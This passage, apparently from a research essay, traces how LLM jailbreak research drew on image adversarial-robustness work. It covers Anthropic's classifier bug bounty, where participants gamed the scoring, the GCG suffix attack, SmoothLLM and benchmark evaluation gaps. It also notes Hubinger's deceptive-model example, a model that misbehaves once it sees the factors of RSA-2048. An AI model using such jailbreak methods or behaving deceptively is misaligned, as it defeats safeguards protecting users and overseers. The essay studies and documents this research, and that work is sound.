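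The defence aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000 for finding it. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But this first version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

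The team then built a version with fewer false alarms. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 24% more computation. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the evidence for its robustness is weaker.

Sharma and colleagues credit no image-domain robustness work when describing their design and tests. They credit Perez for the automated red-teaming that produced extra training examples, so here an alignment red-teaming paper did supply a method. But Perez also jointly supervised the project, so the credit is weaker evidence of how far the method had spread. For combining several imperfect layers of protection, they cite Reason's 1990 "Swiss cheese" model. They ran their bug bounty, a standard practice in computer security, through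 HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They follow a 2024 paper by Doumbouya and colleagues in building test attacks out of simpler jailbreaks. Two of their examples of universal jailbreaks come from the public, one by way of Shen's paper.

Alignment training seems to have contributed as well. Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a way of training a chatbot with written principles, in 2022, but Sharma cites no source for the idea of a constitution when describing the method. Sharma also cites no source for the term "universal", which has nearly the same meaning as in Moosavi-Dezfooli's work on images. "Universal" had probably become an ordinary word among jailbreak researchers by 2025.

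### Have the problems become harder?

Rando and colleagues think the move from images to language models has further slowed a field that was already making slow progress. The image problem was narrow and precisely defined, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may produce little progress.

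Rando and colleagues begin their case for "harder to solve" with attacks. An image attacker can follow a gradient and usually finds something close to the worst case. On text, they say, gradient methods are so inefficient that they come close to random search, and human experts still find better attacks. A defender therefore can't automatically generate strong attacks for testing or training. Defences are also harder to prove secure, because a proof needs a limit on what the attacker may do, and jailbreakers have none. They list SmoothLLM among defences whose security nobody can formally quantify. This is slightly unfair, since Robey's team does give a formula, but the formula depends on an assumption about the attack, and Rando and colleagues object to such assumptions.

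An attack's measured success depends heavily on how researchers evaluate it. GCG's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot was 51% in Robey's main tests, 32% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. When Robey's team used JailbreakBench's requests and judge, they got 2%, so most of the gap comes from what the researchers asked and how they scored the answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing how much a model could write before it was judged could change a success rate by up to 30%. Their judge agreed with people on 93% of HarmBench's examples but only 78% of JailbreakBench's, mostly because it flagged harmless replies.

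Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier must recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it. They answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept this for typical attacks but not for the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable.

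The most serious reply to Rando, Carlini and their two co-authors is that layers of filters may be good enough in practice, and they cite Sharma's paper on this point. They grant that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly study a complicated and partly secret system. Rando and Carlini give Anthropic as their affiliation in the version published in 2026, so they are criticising an approach their own employer uses.

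Sharma's bounty programme is evidence for both sides. It set a definite goal based on ten questions, each with a written scoring guide, which made it a better-defined test than most jailbreak papers offer. Participants spent thousands of hours without reaching that goal. But the most successful ones mainly exploited the scoring. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was the weakest part of their system.

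Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding rather than urgent flaws return to small formal problems like the fixed pixel budget. One of their examples is jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix. SmoothLLM's analysis is already close to such a problem, with a suffix of known length and a count of changed characters. It is the only part of these four papers that proves anything about a defence.

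## Can the authors be sorted into two separate communities?

Several people behind the best-known jailbreak papers, including some members of Zou's team, had worked in both image robustness and alignment. Asking which community jailbreak methods came from therefore wrongly assumes that the two have different members. Their literatures are fairly distinct, though. Zou and colleagues call research on adversarial attacks a "largely separate line of work" from alignment training.

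### The team behind the suffix attack

Six people wrote the paper that introduced GCG. The table gives the affiliations they listed and any image robustness papers they co-wrote that the GCG paper cites.

| Author | Affiliation | Own image robustness papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Zou | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety | None |
| Zifan Wang | Center for AI Safety | A 2021 defence, with Leino and Fredrikson |
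| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Two 2017 papers on attacks, with Wagner |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | None |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch Center for AI | The 2019 analysis of randomised smoothing, with Cohen and Rosenfeld |
| Matt Fredrikson | Carnegie Mellon | The 2021 defence, and a 2016 attack with Papernot and others |

Zou and Wang belonged to the Center for AI Safety, an alignment organisation. Carlini and Nasr worked at Google DeepMind, which Bowman's guide for newcomers lists as part of the alignment community. Four of the six were therefore alignment researchers by employer, while four were image robustness researchers by publication record. Wang and Carlini are in both groups, and the other four are each in one.

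Sorting authors by employer is less reliable, because DeepMind is a large company and most of its research has nothing to do with alignment. Without DeepMind's researchers, only Zou and Wang remain in the alignment group, and even Wang had published a defence for image classifiers.

The funding was also mixed. The Center for AI Safety, an alignment organisation, helped make the attack possible by providing computing for many of the experiments, a contribution that would not show up in a citation count. The grants came from the US military's research agency DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. Judging by its number, the DARPA agreement dates from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

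### What the self-citations show

Members of the team co-wrote five of the 14 image papers they cite, but only one of the other 35 references, the 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

These self-citations make the share of references less informative. Image work led text work by 14 references to 13 only because the team cited itself. Without the six self-citations, image work has 9 of the remaining 43 references (21%) and text work has 12 (28%).

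Self-citations are better evidence of expertise than ordinary citations, though, because researchers know their own work but can copy a citation of a famous paper from someone else's introduction. These self-citations also don't look much like self-promotion. The team names three defences for image classifiers as examples of methods that are "almost never used in practice", and its members had helped write two of them.

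None of the five papers supplies a step of GCG, and two are about defences. But the self-citations show that the team knew image research well, which makes it more likely that it used ideas from that field without crediting them, as it probably did when it optimised suffixes on several models at once.

The discussion of the results contains another example. At least one of the team's suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, but only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest this is partly because they optimised the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They say it is well established in image research that attacks often transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. To test the explanation, they propose training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They cite no source for the finding about images, so a coder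 would record nothing, although it shaped how they interpreted one of their main results.

### Researchers who moved between the fields

Jacob Steinhardt's career shows why it is hard to assign people to one community. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Paul Christiano and four others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits that paper with turning philosophers' concerns about advanced AI into a technical research agenda. In 2018 he published two papers on defending image classifiers, and in 2023 he co-wrote both ARCA and *Jailbroken*. Aditi Raghunathan worked with him on the image defences and on ARCA.

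Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, wanted to end the cycle in which researchers published defences and others soon defeated them. They calculated an upper limit on the error that any attack could cause if it changed the input by no more than a fixed amount, rather than testing a defence against known attacks.

Finding the worst possible attack exactly is usually too hard. They therefore solved an easier problem, called a relaxation, which allows every real attack and some impossible ones. Its worst case is at least as bad as the real one, so it gives a safe upper limit.

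Suppose a network scores "3" ahead of "8" by 2 points for some image. If the relaxation shows that no permitted change can reduce the lead by more than 1.5 points, the label is safe. If it gives a limit of 2.5, the image gets no certificate, even if the worst real attack would reduce the lead by only 1.8.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network, with one hidden layer, to do well on its own certificate. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error rate on handwritten digits above 35%. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter relaxation that applied to a much wider range of networks. The relaxation gave useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained to suit it.

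Neither ARCA nor *Jailbroken* uses this kind of certificate. Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Jailbroken*, had earlier published on image robustness, though a reader might not guess this from the paper's reference list. His earlier papers don't show that he brought any method with him, since a researcher can change subjects without keeping the old tools.

Carlini and Steinhardt also wrote a safety agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Dan Hendrycks and John Schulman. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite it as an example of older agendas that count robustness as part of safety. Carlini had already worked with Christiano in 2018, on the paper about unrestricted adversarial examples. These connections involve few people, but those people helped write several of the papers central to this history.

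### What alignment writers took from image research

Alignment researchers were reading image papers years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot with a suffix. In February 2018, Christiano wrote about how to ensure that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He discussed three approaches and gave published examples of each:

- For adversarial training, he cited *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, both on image classifiers.
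- For verification, which means proving that no bad input exists, he cited the first of the certified-defence papers by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and Reluplex, a tool for proving facts about neural networks.
- For transparency, which means looking inside a model, he cited work on visualising what image networks have learned.

Christiano was quite open about taking these methods from other fields. He said that none of the proposals was new and described himself as an outsider to the relevant areas.

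Christiano also explained why they might not be enough. Adversarial training can only fix the failures the adversary finds, and the adversary will probably miss some. He imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would take about 12 days and the 40th about 35,000 years, but a widely used system might still run into the 40th.

A different problem with verification is that it requires a precise definition of failure. For an image classifier, failure can be defined as the label changing while every pixel stays within 0.1 of its original value, but nobody knows how to define a catastrophe that way.

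Evan Hubinger took up adversarial training in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), part of his research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. He was concerned with bad inputs that an adversary could not construct during training. In an example he credits to Christiano, a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. An adversary without the factors can't write that input, but it can describe it. In the relaxed version, the adversary therefore only has to describe a type of situation, and looks for the description that maximises

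(probability that the situation arises in use) × (probability that the model then behaves unacceptably)

If a situation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising and the model would misbehave in it 90% of the time, its score is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. A situation that arises half the time but causes misbehaviour only once in 10,000 cases scores 0.00005, so the adversary would report the first situation.

This is very different from an image attack because there is no original input to alter, no limit on the change, and no gradient to follow back to the pixels. Hubinger credits Christiano with the framework and names no paper on adversarial images. Within two years, an alignment researcher could discuss adversarial training at length and treat it as an idea from his own community.

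The tally for Ziegler and colleagues splits the credit for adversarial training between image research (Goodfellow) and alignment (Christiano and Hubinger), but the basic idea in all three traces back to image research. Hubinger got the framework from Christiano, who had pointed to Goodfellow's paper. Ziegler's team also trained its classifier on actual examples instead of descriptions, which is closer to Goodfellow's procedure than to Hubinger's.

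A few well-read individuals don't show what the wider alignment community thought, and its members have given different accounts of its views. Christiano wrote in 2018 that safety researchers had historically been "extremely pessimistic about reliability". In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI wrote that the safety community had often expected robustness to be solved naturally as systems became more capable. FAR.AI disagreed, partly because game-playing systems like AlphaZero were superhuman and still highly vulnerable to attack.

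The two accounts may be compatible, since Christiano thought the pessimists were imagining models much smarter than their overseers. But if FAR.AI was right, much of the community paid little attention to robustness research until a few months before GCG appeared, even though some of its members were doing that research.

### Sorting the citations by author

The tallies sort papers by topic. Because so many authors crossed between fields, the results could depend on that choice. The table shows the four method citations in Zou's paper sorted instead by the cited authors' earlier work.

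| Work credited | What Zou's team took from it | Category by topic | Category by author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Targeting the start of the answer | Text | Image robustness |
| Wei and colleagues | Targeting the start of the answer | Text | Image robustness or alignment |
| Shin and colleagues | Shortlisting and testing replacement tokens | Text | Text |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Using the gradient to score replacements | Text | Text |

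Text work's share falls from four of four citations to two of four. The category of the other two depends on how Steinhardt, who wrote *Jailbroken* with two co-authors, is classified. Classifying him by his image defences gives both citations to image work, while classifying him by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives one to image work and one to alignment. Both codes are defensible, and a third reader might say that one author out of three shouldn't decide the category.

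The two citations for the attack's search procedure stay where they were, so the finding that the search came from text research still holds. The origin of the attack's objective is much less certain, because the two citations that move are both for the objective.

ARCA could count as a fifth method citation, since Zou and colleagues describe their search as following the approach of HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA. The tally leaves it out because they built the search on AutoPrompt and suggested that a version based on ARCA might work better. If ARCA were included, all five method citations would count as text work when sorted by topic, but still only two when sorted by author, because Steinhardt and Raghunathan both worked on ARCA.

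Sorting citations by author would also change the tallies for papers that build on GCG. Geisler's paper and HarmBench each have only one text method citation, to Zou's team. That citation would move to image robustness or alignment, leaving both papers with no text method citations.

Topic is still a better basis than authorship for tracing a procedure. Sorting by author would count everything Carlini writes as image research, even when he is testing text attacks such as ARCA. Sorting by author does suit this citation fairly well, because what Zou's team took from the cited paper came from attacks through images. But HotFlip's method of scoring tokens would be the same whoever used it next, so tracing it back requires looking at what each paper did.

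### Two large studies of other divisions

Researchers have measured divisions among people who work on AI risks, but not the division between robustness and alignment. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics. They use "ethics" to mean research on problems such as bias, privacy and accountability.

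They labelled papers using two lists of keywords, one for safety and one for ethics. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then classified authors by their papers and looked at which authors had written papers together.

The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "red teaming", "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness". A paper by Carlini and Zou would therefore count as a collaboration within safety, as would one by two people who had only ever done red-teaming. The overall figure could be just as high whether robustness and alignment researchers constantly worked together or never did.

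The figure also seems to exclude mixed authors, who are the hardest to classify. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. It is odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the numbers fit if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. For every 100 collaborations between safety and ethics, the two percentages then imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within one field. Mixed authors were 51% of the 4,564 people in the network, so about half the authors don't belong clearly to either side, even for the division that the study measures.

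Another limitation of the study for questions of lineage is that it measures co-authorship, not citation. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that it misses influence between people who never work together. The link from HotFlip to GCG is an example, since the two papers share no authors.

Silva and Oduro instead studied whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 based on their titles and abstracts. None of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety research named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract.

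Their rules separate image robustness from work on language models by target. Adversarial robustness counts as "reliability" when the target is a narrow vision model and as "safety" when it is a large language model. Projected gradient descent therefore belongs to reliability when Mądry's team uses it on images and to safety when Geisler's team uses it on text. The same researchers could be placed in either field for using the same method, depending on the target.

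The definitions differ greatly. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from *Mind the Gap!* for papers that appeared in both studies. The labels matched for 81.1% of the papers labeled ethics in the earlier study, but for only 27.3% of those labeled safety. Silva and Oduro classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

Silva and Oduro also found that safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same period, the share about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Robustness researchers switching from images to chatbots could have caused much of that increase, but so could newcomers who had never worked on images. Silva and Oduro classified papers and did not follow their authors, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.
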